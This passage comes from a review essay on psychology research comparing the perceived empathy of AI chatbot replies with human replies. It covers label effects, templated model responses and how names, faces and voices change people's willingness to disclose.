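| Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Dermatologists writing to their own patients | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

In only two of the 15 studies did professionals reply to their own patients with access to their records. The AI's advantage was well below average in both, and in one the professionals were rated more empathetic. Two studies are too few to prove that knowing the patient eliminates the AI's advantage, but most of the evidence comes from professionals writing to strangers, where a human has the least advantage over a machine. The neurology study was the only one to use a validated empathy questionnaire, and it found the smallest advantage for a chatbot, but it covered only four patient emails. Most of the other studies used a single question, such as how empathetic the reply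 was.

Every study also compared written text, which leaves out the nods and tone of voice that convey much of a doctor's concern in person. None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. This is a serious limitation for testing Reis and Shaver's model, in which responsiveness is the discloser's own impression, because an onlooker can tell whether a reply expresses care but not whether Dana would feel cared for.

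### Crisis responders

In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy experiences and five of unhappy ones. They collected replies from GPT-4 and from people who were asked to try to be kind. Across four experiments, 556 participants read pairs of replies, one from each source, and rated how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5.

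In the first experiment, the human replies came from the best five of ten online writers, as ranked by a panel of students and research assistants. Participants rated the AI's replies at 4.08 and the human replies at 3.50. In the third experiment, the human replies came from five volunteers trained to answer a crisis line in Toronto. The AI's replies again scored 4.08, and the volunteers' scored 3.47. Participants who did not know who had written the replies chose the AI's as the better one 74 percent of the time. The AI's advantage was smaller, but still significant, when participants knew who had written each reply. It was larger for unhappy experiences than for happy ones.

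The crisis responders did no better than the online writers, so they are a less impressive benchmark. They trained to help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions and hear how someone sounds, and writing one reply to a stranger's paragraph uses little of that skill. The study also included only five responders, so it is better evidence about those five than about crisis workers in general.

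In the fourth experiment, where everyone knew which replies came from the AI, 58 participants rated how well each one conveyed the three parts of responsiveness.

| Part of responsiveness | AI | Crisis responders | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.23 | 2.99 | 0.51 |
| Validation | 3.54 | 3.24 | 0.59 |
| Caring | 3.24 | 2.69 | 1.02 |

The AI's largest advantage was in ratings of caring. Mind perception theory suggests the opposite, since people doubt that a machine feels anything. However, raters judged whether a reply expressed empathy, support or concern, and they could agree that it did without believing that the AI felt anything.

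Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that responsiveness partly explained why participants rated the AI as more compassionate. This is limited support for Reis and Shaver's model, because responsiveness includes caring, which means nearly the same thing as compassion. The model also links responsiveness to how close the discloser feels, and nobody in these experiments had disclosed anything.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people received replies to their own messages. These recipients generally rated the AI's replies as more responsive and supportive than human ones, although believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. So the advantage can extend to recipients as well as onlookers, but it doesn't always appear. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants thought GPT-4o's support was about as effective as support from another participant.

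### Newer models and live conversation

Most of these results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Howcroft and colleagues found a larger advantage for GPT-4 (1.03) than for GPT-3.5 (0.51), but the difference was not significant. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on health questions from Reddit. Doctors' replies again received more negative ratings for empathy than the models' replies. Raters were also less likely to call GPT-5's replies empathetic than Gemini's.

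Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked more than 1,100 people to rate relationship advice on three kinds of empathy: cognitive (understanding), emotional (sharing feelings) and motivational (wanting to help). Participants consistently rated the AI's advice higher for cognitive and motivational empathy. Festor and colleagues do not list emotional empathy among the AI's consistent advantages.

Less evidence comes from live conversation. Participants in Telari and colleagues' study had live conversations, but only with a chatbot. In the study of reception nurses, patients spoke to a system that transcribed their words for GPT-3.5 and read its answers aloud, but raters judged only the transcripts. Howcroft and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 and found none that compared voice-enabled chatbots with health professionals.

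A live conversation could change the result in either direction. A person can notice and correct a mistake, hear that someone is close to tears, or ask what happened next, and a chatbot can do some of this too. Neither can do so in a single written reply, so comparing such replies mostly tests how well each one writes.

### What earns the ratings

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues to look for the features that made the chatbot's replies seem more empathic than the doctors'. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and rate one reply, and the chatbot's replies again scored higher for empathy (3.25 against 2.60). Student coders who did not know that the study involved AI recorded what each reply contained. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, reassurance and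 signs of listening. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed (2.42 for the doctors and 1.11 for the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 3).

Longer replies look less hurried, so length probably explains part of the empathy rating. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than plastic surgery staff's, but its brief ones did not. But length can't explain the whole rating. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), people with a background in psychology replied to Reddit posts, averaging 234 words per reply. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were just as long on average, while those from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were much shorter. All three models still scored higher for empathy than the human writers, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

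Gueorguieva and colleagues then labelled the parts of each reply with ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, giving advice or validating a feeling. Most of the models' replies followed the same template. A reply might express sympathy, then restate the problem and validate the feeling, then give advice and end with encouragement. A reply to Dana might read, "I'm sorry about the promotion. Anyone would feel hurt after expecting it. You could ask your manager for feedback, and one decision doesn't define your worth."

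The full template, which allows some of these steps to repeat, matched 83 to 90 percent of the three models' replies and 40 percent of replies by people with a psychology background. It matched 60 to 83 percent of replies from newer models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) and 6 percent of popular replies by Reddit users. The human replies were more varied. In the first study, 17 percent of them mentioned something about the writer's own life, and none of the models' replies did. The models also rarely asked questions.

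The template closely fits Reis and Shaver's definition of responsiveness. Restating Dana's problem suggests understanding, normalising her feelings validates them, and saying sorry suggests care. When Ruth does these things, Dana has evidence that Ruth has listened and taken her side. The same reply from a model that validates nearly everyone is much weaker evidence, because the model would probably have validated Dana whatever she had said. Only its restatement of her problem still depends on what she wrote. Someone who sees a single reply can't know that the model validates nearly everyone.

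In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton attributes this way of writing to an effect like the wisdom of the crowd. At a livestock fair in 1906, hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton later found that the average guess was close to the truth, although individual guesses varied widely. A language model learns from a vast number of human attempts to comfort someone, and Thornton argues that combining them removes the clumsy parts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton describes the result as "a synthesis of human empathy" rather than AI empathy.

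Thornton's account explains both the high ratings and the sameness. It also fits Gueorguieva and colleagues' finding that the models and people with a psychology background used the same tactics most often, but the models used them more consistently.

The comparison is limited because an ox has one true weight, while the best way to comfort someone depends on the person. Models also don't simply reproduce what people usually write. Reddit users talked about their own experiences in 68 percent of their replies, so a model that imitated them would do so often. Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Raters in these studies make nearly the same judgement, so the models may do well partly because they were trained to produce replies that people prefer.

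### The dispute over the word "empathy"

Howcroft and colleagues say their findings challenge a 2019 British government review, which called empathy and compassion essential human skills that AI cannot replicate. Whether the findings contradict the review depends on what empathy means.

The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy. On this view, empathising means feeling something of what another person feels and choosing to spend limited time and attention on them. If Ruth misses her train to hear about Dana's promotion, Dana learns that she matters to Ruth. A chatbot would give anyone the same attention and gives up nothing by doing so. The psychologist Molly Crockett makes a related distinction between "thin" and "thick" empathy.

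*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI's expressions of empathy make recipients feel, deliberately leaving aside whether AI can have empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that feeling understood and cared for could improve people's lives, whatever produced the words. They add that AI doesn't tire of other people's troubles or favour its own group, though their evidence for this was mostly their own informal testing of ChatGPT.

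Despite their praise, they consider it dishonest to use such a system without telling people what it is. They warn that people who get used to unlimited sympathy may find ordinary human sympathy cold, and that a chatbot may validate someone's wish to exploit a partner. They also accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort for them, which is close to Perry's argument.

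The two sides therefore disagree more about what matters than about what AI is. Inzlicht and Cameron, writing with Wenger, themselves argued that AI cannot share a feeling or have a genuine motive to help. Inzlicht and Perry have since written a review with two colleagues, *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). It concludes that people rate AI's language higher for empathy, but rate text lower when they believe an AI wrote it and still prefer human empathy.

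Some researchers would rather replace the word "empathy" with more specific terms. Mark Davis, a psychologist who has long studied empathy, told the Association for Psychological Science that claims about AI should specify whether people are getting signs of being understood, compassion or something else. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, argue that the capacities an AI needs depend on its use, and give three medical examples that require different capacities. These distinctions help with designing a system, but they don't resolve Perry's objection, because a more precise name for what the chatbot provides won't satisfy someone who wants a friend's concern.

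### What ratings can settle

If a thousand people read both replies and most preferred the chatbot's to Ruth's, that would be good evidence that the chatbot's reply expresses understanding and care more clearly. The studies already support this for single written replies, at least when the human writers are strangers to the person in distress.

It wouldn't show that the chatbot understood Dana better. The raters know only what Dana wrote, so they can't check whether a reply fits the rest of her life. Ruth might write something seemingly unsympathetic, such as "You hated that department anyway," and be right about what Dana needed to hear. The choice of raters also matters. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) reports that the university's researchers found people without expertise were worse than AI models at judging empathy in text conversations,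 while the models came close to human experts. But even an expert can't overrule Dana on whether she feels understood.

Telari and colleagues' experiments suggest that a warm reply from a chatbot can make people feel understood and closer to the chatbot. People's own ratings can show whether they feel understood, but not whether the chatbot feels concern. Ratings can also test the part of Perry's argument that concerns recipients. If people value empathy because someone chose to give it, the same sentence should comfort them less once they learn that a chatbot wrote it.

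## What changes when people know the reply came from an AI

A label effect is a change in how people respond to the same message when they believe an AI, not a person, wrote it. Perry's argument predicts a label effect and Reis and Shaver's model is compatible with one, but Nass and Moon's account is hard to reconcile with one.

### Separating the writer from the label

When people compare a reply they know came from a chatbot with one they know came from a person, both the wording and their belief about the writer differ. Researchers can separate the two by labelling some replies correctly and others falsely. Ruben and colleagues did this with the medical questions from Reddit. Each participant read one reply by either a doctor or ChatGPT, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

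| | Label says doctor | Label says chatbot | Effect of the chatbot label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 | −0.35 |
| Doctor wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 | −0.25 |
| Chatbot's advantage | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

Each row shows the same text under different labels, and each column shows different texts under the same label. On average, replies written by the chatbot scored 1.02 points higher, and replies labeled as the chatbot's scored 0.30 points lower. The chatbot label lowered scores by about the same amount whoever had written the reply (the difference between −0.35 and −0.25 was not significant).

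Outside a laboratory, most labels are true. With true labels, the chatbot scored 3.30 and the doctors 2.58. This lead of 0.72 is the gain from the chatbot's text minus the loss from the AI label. A study that uses only true labels measures just this net difference, so a tie could mean that neither the text nor the label matters, or that their effects cancel out.

Participants gave the highest score to chatbot replies they thought a doctor had written, which gives clinics a reason not to tell patients when they use AI. But Ruben and colleagues call telling patients an ethical imperative.

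Their result comes from people who noticed and remembered the label. The analysis left out 1,030 of the 2,484 recruits, mostly or entirely for failing checks that included naming the supposed author. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the doctor label and 476 the chatbot label. Unless the researchers assigned the labels unevenly, many more people must have missed or disbelieved the chatbot label than the doctor label.

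### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

Ruben and colleagues' participants only imagined being the patient. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used the same design in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, but their participants described a difficult situation of their own and later read a reply to it. The reply came from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person, and its source was labelled correctly or incorrectly. According to a course page from cjleelab, the AI's replies matched the median length of the human ones, so length cannot explain the results as it might in the Reddit comparison.

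Participants then rated how heard the reply made them feel, which Yin and colleagues define as feeling understood, validated and valued. This is close to Reis and Shaver's definition of responsiveness. The AI's messages made people feel more heard than the human messages did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. Wakslak said in USC's news release (2024) that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that when the labels were true, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a person.

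The Reddit doctors lost to an openly labelled chatbot, while these writers tied with one, probably because the human replies differed in quality. The doctors had quickly written short, unpaid answers, so the chatbot's text had a large enough lead to win even with its label. Yin and colleagues' writers had no training either, but they had been asked to respond to one person's trouble. The tie is therefore specific to these writers and this 2023 chatbot. Better human replies would have put people ahead, while a better chatbot could have won despite the label.

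Participants also reported some unease when they learned that a sympathetic message came from an AI. Even so, the AI's replies were associated with more hope and less distress. Outside raters who compared the replies found that the AI kept to emotional support, while people tended to add practical suggestions.

### The same replies under two names

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants. People shared emotional situations and received replies written by a language model. The experiments varied only whether the replies were labelled as coming from an AI or a human. In one study, according to Nautilus, 1,000 people described a recent emotional experience, and half of them expected an answer from ChatGPT.

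People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, and they felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Hebrew University reports that they also found the replies more authentic. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different delays and different language models, so it is unlikely to depend on one model's style. But an AI wrote all the replies, so these studies cannot show how people would have rated human writing.

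Some participants whose reply was presented as human-written suspected that the writer had used AI, and they rated the reply as less empathic and supportive. They may have suspected AI because they already found the reply bland, so the suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings.

An experiment on medical advice avoids this problem because the researchers decided who would think AI was involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) attributed advice to a human, to an AI, or to a human working with an AI. People rated the advice as 0.27 standard deviations less empathic under the AI label than under the human one, and 0.26 less under the joint label. If this holds between friends, Ruth's admission that a chatbot helped her write a kind message would make it seem less empathic, by almost as much as if she said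 the chatbot wrote it all. It may not hold, since Dana knows Ruth and can guess which parts she meant.

Rubin and colleagues' participants also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. Nautilus reports that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for a human response rather than get an AI's reply immediately. A reply two years later would be of little use to most people upset about a breakup, so these answers probably express a refusal to accept sympathy from a machine more than a real plan to wait.

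### Choosing a person and preferring the AI's reply

In the first study by Wenger and colleagues, participants read 20 short accounts of suffering and imagined each one happening to them. In one, they arrive at their parents' house, planning to finally tell their father how much they care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. After each account, participants chose between two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply from the source they had picked. The labels were always true, and GPT-4o wrote the AI's replies.

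The last column shows the advantage in points on a seven-point scale. For Study 1, it combines ratings of the reply with ratings of how the reply made people feel. For the other studies, it covers only whether people felt comforted, cared for and validated.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Five student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
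| 2 | 196 students | The same kind of assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Online participants, one for each person | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Study 4 used participants' own experiences instead of imagined accounts. Each person described six experiences, good and bad, from work, relationships and personal struggles, and chose whether a human or the AI should respond to each. The researchers then obtained replies to two of the experiences, one for which the person had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI. Of the 148 participants, 140 came back to read the replies. The AI's replies again scored higher for empathy and for making people feel heard.

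Wenger and colleagues call this combination the "AI empathy choice paradox", though it is less paradoxical than the name suggests. People chose a deck before they saw the reply, so their choice could reflect what they wanted or expected, while their rating reflected the reply itself. They also picked the AI about four times in ten, so their preference for humans was not strong.

Participants may sometimes have picked the AI deck out of curiosity. Chance could also explain why 16 percent of the students in Study 2 chose the AI in most trials, even if none of them preferred it. If every student had picked the human deck with the same probability of 57.8 percent on each trial, about 17 or 18 percent would still have chosen the AI most of the time. Choices varied more from person to person in Studies 1 and 4, so the quarter who mostly chose the AI there probably include some who did prefer it.

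The quality of the human replies made a large difference. When Wenger and colleagues replaced the assistants' replies with better ones that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, the AI's advantage fell from 0.84 to 0.21, and students chose the human more often. The AI also had no reliable advantage over good human replies in participants' ratings of how connected they felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed.

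Study 4 is the closest of the four to Yin and colleagues' experiment, because people received a stranger's response to their own troubles. Yin and colleagues found that AI and human responses did equally well when labeled truthfully, while in Study 4 the AI did slightly better. The newer model may explain the difference, but so may the choice of situations. People decided which experiences to send to the AI, and they may have saved for a human the ones that were hardest to answer.

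In every study the human was a stranger. Cameron said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people may accept less skilful empathy from someone they know well, such as a best friend who "is not the greatest empathizer". If so, the preference for humans would be stronger when the human is someone close, such as Ruth.

### When the label made little difference

One experiment found no significant label effect in a search for a partner, where such an effect might seem most likely. For *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues told people in Germany and Canada in June 2023 that a new algorithm would match them with someone compatible. Participants answered ten questions from the Fast Friends Procedure. Some were then told that their match was a person, and others that it was an AI. All of them read the same answers to the ten questions, written by ChatGPT running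 on GPT-3.5. A journal version, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, followed in 2026.

The 307 people in the analysis did not feel significantly closer to a match presented as a person than to one presented as an AI. Closeness averaged 4.11 and 3.85, respectively, on a seven-point scale of overlapping circles. Interest in love, friendship or sex with the match did not differ significantly either, averaging 3.17 for the person and 3.00 for the AI out of 5. People did see the AI as less humanlike and less conscious. Szczuka and colleagues conclude that the quality of the text matters more than its source.

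Their analysis was likely to understate the label effect because it adjusted for how much people liked the answers, and people liked the same answers less when they came from a supposed AI (5.09 against 5.39). If the label reduces closeness by making the answers less appealing, the adjustment removes part of its effect. Even without the adjustment, the difference in closeness would probably not have been significant, at about 0.16 standard deviations with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to nearly 0.4. That range includes the effects found for medical advice and the lower closeness that Kleinert and colleagues found when students thought their partner was an AI, so the experiment doesn't contradict those findings. The researchers also had to remove 192 of the 543 recruits for not correctly identifying their match as a person or an AI, and they ended with fewer people than planned.

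The matches also never replied to what participants had written about themselves. They described their own lives, as people do in a dating profile, and offered no comfort. If the label mainly weakens expressions of care, dating profiles are unlikely to show its effect.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), participants rated advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any measure. But 31 percent of the original recruits had failed to recall their instructions, so the second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page and added a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 against 3.91) and emotional empathy (3.08 against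 3.41).

Festor and colleagues describe this as a partial bias against AI, because the label did not significantly affect ratings of understanding or of the motive to help. But they used a strict significance threshold of 1 percent. At the usual 5 percent, the second experiment would have shown a label effect on all four measures. Their results agree with the earlier studies better than their conclusion suggests. The effect is modest, and people have to notice the label for it to appear.

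It can also reverse, as it did in the experiment where Raveendhran and Foulk's participants found GPT-4o's support more effective under an AI label.

### Why the label might matter

Perry's explanation starts with effort, which Wenger and colleagues asked about directly. People felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort. But in all four studies they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so they should have chosen the AI if effort was all they wanted. Perhaps they were estimating how long such a reply would take a person to write, since it makes little sense to ask how much effort a machine made.

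Perceived effort was more strongly linked to feeling heard for human replies than for AI replies. In Study 2, each additional point of perceived effort went with an increase of 1.09 points in feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 points for AI replies. Study 3 showed the same pattern, but the difference was not significant in the smaller Study 4. People seem to value effort mainly for what it shows about the responder.

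Perry develops this idea in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), arguing that real empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person is. Empathy that requires no effort or sacrifice changes these expectations less. The psychologist Desmond Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship that someone can turn to later. On this view, Dana can also infer from Ruth's missed train that Ruth will probably be there next time. This fits social penetration theory, which gives weight to expected rewards.

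In a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) described experiments that varied the effort of both the storyteller and the responder. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. The theory does not easily explain why label effects also appear with strangers. A paid online writer whom Dana will never meet has made her no promise about the future, yet people still prefer messages labeled as a stranger's to those labeled as AI. They may be applying a habit they learned with friends, or the label may matter for some other reason.

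One such reason is that a machine's sympathy can seem false. If a chatbot writes "My heart aches for you", Dana has grounds to doubt that it feels anything. "It was the way they told you that hurt" expresses only an understanding of what happened, which she can check against her own experience. If authenticity is the problem, the label should weaken the first sentence more than the second. Consistent with this, Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. Wenger and colleagues found that the AI had a larger advantage when its replies expressed concern than when they claimed to share the person's experience. Mind perception theory predicts the same pattern.

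A more ordinary explanation may be that people dislike or distrust AI in general, and so rate its replies lower on other qualities as well as empathy. In Reis and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered the perceived reliability of the advice by 0.28 standard deviations, as much as it lowered perceived empathy. In Ruben and colleagues' study, the label lowered trust by 0.36 points, slightly more than it lowered empathy. According to USC's release, the label had less effect on people who felt more positively about AI.

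General dislike of AI cannot be the whole explanation, though. It would not explain why the label lowered ratings most for replies about feelings, or why the label had no effect on how comprehensible people found the medical advice. Medical studies may also make distrust look more important than it is in a personal conversation. "Doctor" implies training and legal responsibility as well as humanity, so a reader who trusts a doctor's reply more than a chatbot's may be thinking about qualifications. Most plausibly, people rate almost anything an AI writes slightly lower, and lower still when it claims to have feelings.

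Better experiments could separate these explanations. Suppose Dana receives either instructions for appealing a promotion decision or a message of sympathy, labelled as written by a human or by an AI. If general distrust of AI is the cause, the AI label should lower her rating of both messages by a similar amount, but if the cause is a perceived lack of authenticity or effort, it should lower her rating of the sympathy more.

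To separate the effect of authenticity from that of effort, an experimenter needs two human writers. One feels for Dana and types a single line in ten seconds, while the other feels nothing but spends half an hour on a reply because the job demands it. If Dana knows all this and prefers the quick line, authenticity matters more to her than effort. The experimenter could also tell some participants that they will meet the writer next week. If people value empathy because it predicts how the writer will treat them later, a human label should matter more to these participants than to those who will never hear from the writer again.

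These results don't settle whether an AI's empathy has value. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doubts that it is real. This example supports the value of AI empathy less than it seems to, because the parent does care, while someone who doubts that a chatbot cares may be right.

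### Whether familiarity is shrinking the effect

Festor and colleagues suggest that people may mind the AI label less because they are getting used to friendly text from AI. Some evidence supports this. People with positive attitudes to AI tend to show a smaller label effect, and Wenger and colleagues cite a finding that good experiences with AI can reduce people's aversion to it. But Cameron told Penn State in October 2026 that people who use AI more often do not tend to choose its empathy more. Festor and colleagues' second experiment also brought back the label effect just by making the label harder to miss, which suggests that the effect did not show in the first because participants were not paying attention to the label.

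The dates don't show a decline either. Szczuka and colleagues collected their null result in June 2023, before several of the studies that found an effect. The experiments also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so we can't learn much about changing attitudes by comparing an early one with a late one. A researcher could learn more by showing Yin and colleagues' original messages, with the same labels, to new participants every year. Because the messages would stay the same, the researcher wouldn't mistake better models for more accepting readers.

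Such a study would need to track the ratings under the human label as well as the gap between the human and AI labels. Perry warned in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people come to assume AI wrote them all. The gap would then shrink because people no longer put much trust in a human name. The chatbot would comfort Dana no more than before, but she would have begun to wonder whether Ruth wrote her own messages.

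## How names, voices, faces and claimed feelings change the response

A chatbot labelled as AI can still have a woman's name and a smiling photograph, and often say that it feels sorry. Researchers call these features anthropomorphic cues because they suggest a human. CASA predicts that people respond more socially when a machine displays enough of them. Mind perception theory points to a possible drawback for designers, because a chatbot that seems able to care may also seem able to judge.

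Designers can vary four kinds of cue.

| Kind of cue | What a designer varies | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and identity | A name, a picture, an animated face, a body in virtual space | Attributed mind, trust, disclosure |
| Voice | Speech or text, and how expressive the speech is | Trust, disclosure, effects on well-being |
| Conversational style | Informality, warmth, follow-up questions, speed of reply | Willingness to disclose, closeness, trust |
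| Claims about itself | Feelings, memories, a childhood, a body | Attributed feeling, intimacy, unease |

In a doctoral thesis on how consumers respond to humanlike design, Li distinguishes looking human from seeming to have a human mind. Li's three experiments and meta-analysis suggest that pictures mainly affect whether something looks human, while words mainly affect whether it seems to have a human mind. In Reis and Shaver's model, intimacy comes from feeling understood, so a chatbot's words should matter more for intimacy than its looks.

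### A human picture or a human way of talking

Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, directly compared the effects of a chatbot's appearance and its wording. They showed 248 users of a Chinese survey platform a video in which someone who cannot sleep asks a chatbot for help, and asked them to imagine being that person. The chatbot's picture was either a cartoon human or a robot, and its wording was either humanlike ("What can I do for you?") or mechanical ("Please enter a question"). Participants then rated how willing they would be to tell it various things, from their taste in music to the length of their longest relationship.

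| Willingness to disclose (1 to 7) | Humanlike style | Mechanical style |
|---|---|---|
| Human picture | 5.36 | 4.05 |
| Robot picture | 5.08 | 4.47 |

On average, the humanlike style raised willingness by almost a point, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The picture made almost no difference overall, but the style mattered about twice as much when the picture was human. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a human picture leads people to expect human conversation, so a mechanical reply disappoints them. The evidence that this disappointment lowers willingness is weak, because the difference between the two pictures in the mechanical style (4.05 against 4.47) was not quite significant.

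The comparison between looks and words was also uneven. Changing the chatbot's conversational style shifted how humanlike people found the conversation by 2.6 standard deviations, while changing its picture shifted how humanlike they found its appearance by only 1.3. A photograph of a real person might have had more effect, for better or worse.

The mechanical chatbot also seemed less responsive. When the person in the video said they had been very upset, it asked them to enter a question. Participants may have preferred the other version because it was more responsive, whether or not it seemed more human. They also felt their information was more secure with it, although the two versions did not differ in how they stored data. Nobody in the experiment disclosed anything, so the results concern only what people thought they would do.

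In *Positive emotional responses to anthropomorphic virtual learning assistants among university students*, humanlike wording alone increased social presence, the sense of being with someone, by 1.14 standard deviations. A humanlike style doesn't have to be casual. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cox and Ooi in which a formal style seemed to encourage people to disclose sensitive health information. Dana might likewise want her doctor to speak more formally than her friend.

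### Faces and the feeling of being watched

Chen and colleagues review earlier experiments on faces, which contradict each other. Stock and colleagues found that people were more likely to disclose to a chatbot that looked very human than to one that looked less human or had no body. Pickard and Roster found that people disclosed more to a faceless system than to a human or to a system with a humanlike face. In an experiment by Lee and Lee, people liked a psychotherapy chatbot more when its profile picture looked more human, but the picture had no significant effect on what they disclosed.

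An experiment by Sah and Peng suggests why a face can discourage people from disclosing information. They varied the pictures and language of a health website that asked people for information. Humanlike pictures made people more aware of how they appeared to others, so they disclosed less. Humanlike language made the website seem more social, and people disclosed more.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of conversational interfaces, links several of these results to fear of judgement. The more strongly people feel that someone is present, the more judged they may feel. In Pickard and Roster's experiment, people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a face than to an animated figure or a human interviewer. A humanlike face may therefore remove one of the main reasons to confide in a machine.

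The subject of the conversation probably matters. Pickard and colleagues had found earlier that people preferred an animated interviewer for negative and sensitive information, but a human for positive and less threatening information. Dana might admit to an empty chat window that she doubts her ability, but prefer to see a face when she has good news. Differences in subject would explain some of the disagreement between studies, since people have little to hold back from a face when the question is about music.

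Cues other than a face can also increase the fear of judgement. Cox reports that people can worry about privacy when a chatbot precisely recalls what they said in an earlier session.

### A companion in the room

Virtual embodiment gives a chatbot a body that seems to share the user's surroundings. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) studied how 17 people who already had close relationships with AI companions imagined them with such a body. Twelve called the companion a close friend and five called the relationship romantic.

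For three weeks, participants photographed everyday situations in which they used a companion or would have liked one. The researchers used AI to add companions to the photos, as they might look through mixed-reality glasses, and then interviewed the participants about the pictures.

Participants expected a body to make the companion feel more present and supportive, but also more intrusive. A definite form would leave less to the imagination, and other people might notice a relationship that had been private. Participants also saw a greater risk of becoming dependent or revealing too much. Dana can decide what her text-based confidant looks like and when it is there, but she couldn't if it had a body.

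Nobody in the study used such glasses, and the participants came from online communities for people with AI companions. Their answers show what might matter to committed users, but not how close anyone would feel to an embodied companion.

### Names and voices

The simplest cue is a name. In an experiment by Warren-Smith and colleagues, 22 participants each talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. One was introduced as "Sam", a human research assistant, and the other as "Chatbot D12". Participants disclosed more to Sam. Dolan reports that most participants suspected both were chatbots, but they still thought Sam was more capable of acting and feeling.

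This fits Nass and Moon's idea that a cue can trigger a social script even when people know they are dealing with a machine. But participants who were only fairly sure that Sam was a chatbot had some reason to be considerate, because Sam might have been a person. Sam's name also came with a claim to be human, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Participants told Sam more but rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Their answers to D12 also expressed stronger emotions, so those answers may have been no less personal.

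Voice is harder to study as a single cue, because speaking to a chatbot differs from typing in ways unrelated to how human it seems. When Dana types, she can delete a sentence before sending it, and nobody in the next room can overhear her. A voice could make her feel less alone and still lead her to say less. Experiments that compare a voice with an animated face, as Pickard and Roster's did, test the effect of the face. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, found no significant effects of text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice on loneliness or emotional dependence.

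### Live conversations in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on these cues. In the main experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted in their own languages with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday topics. All of them knew it was an AI.

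The researchers varied one set of cues for how humanlike the AI's presentation was and another for how sociable it was. The humanlike version had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and replies of uneven speed and length, while the other had a robot emoji and a uniform delivery. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other was factual.

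Each bundle raised ratings of how humanlike the chatbot was by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together raised them by 0.39 points. The bundles did not significantly raise ratings of how conscious, intelligent or competent it was.

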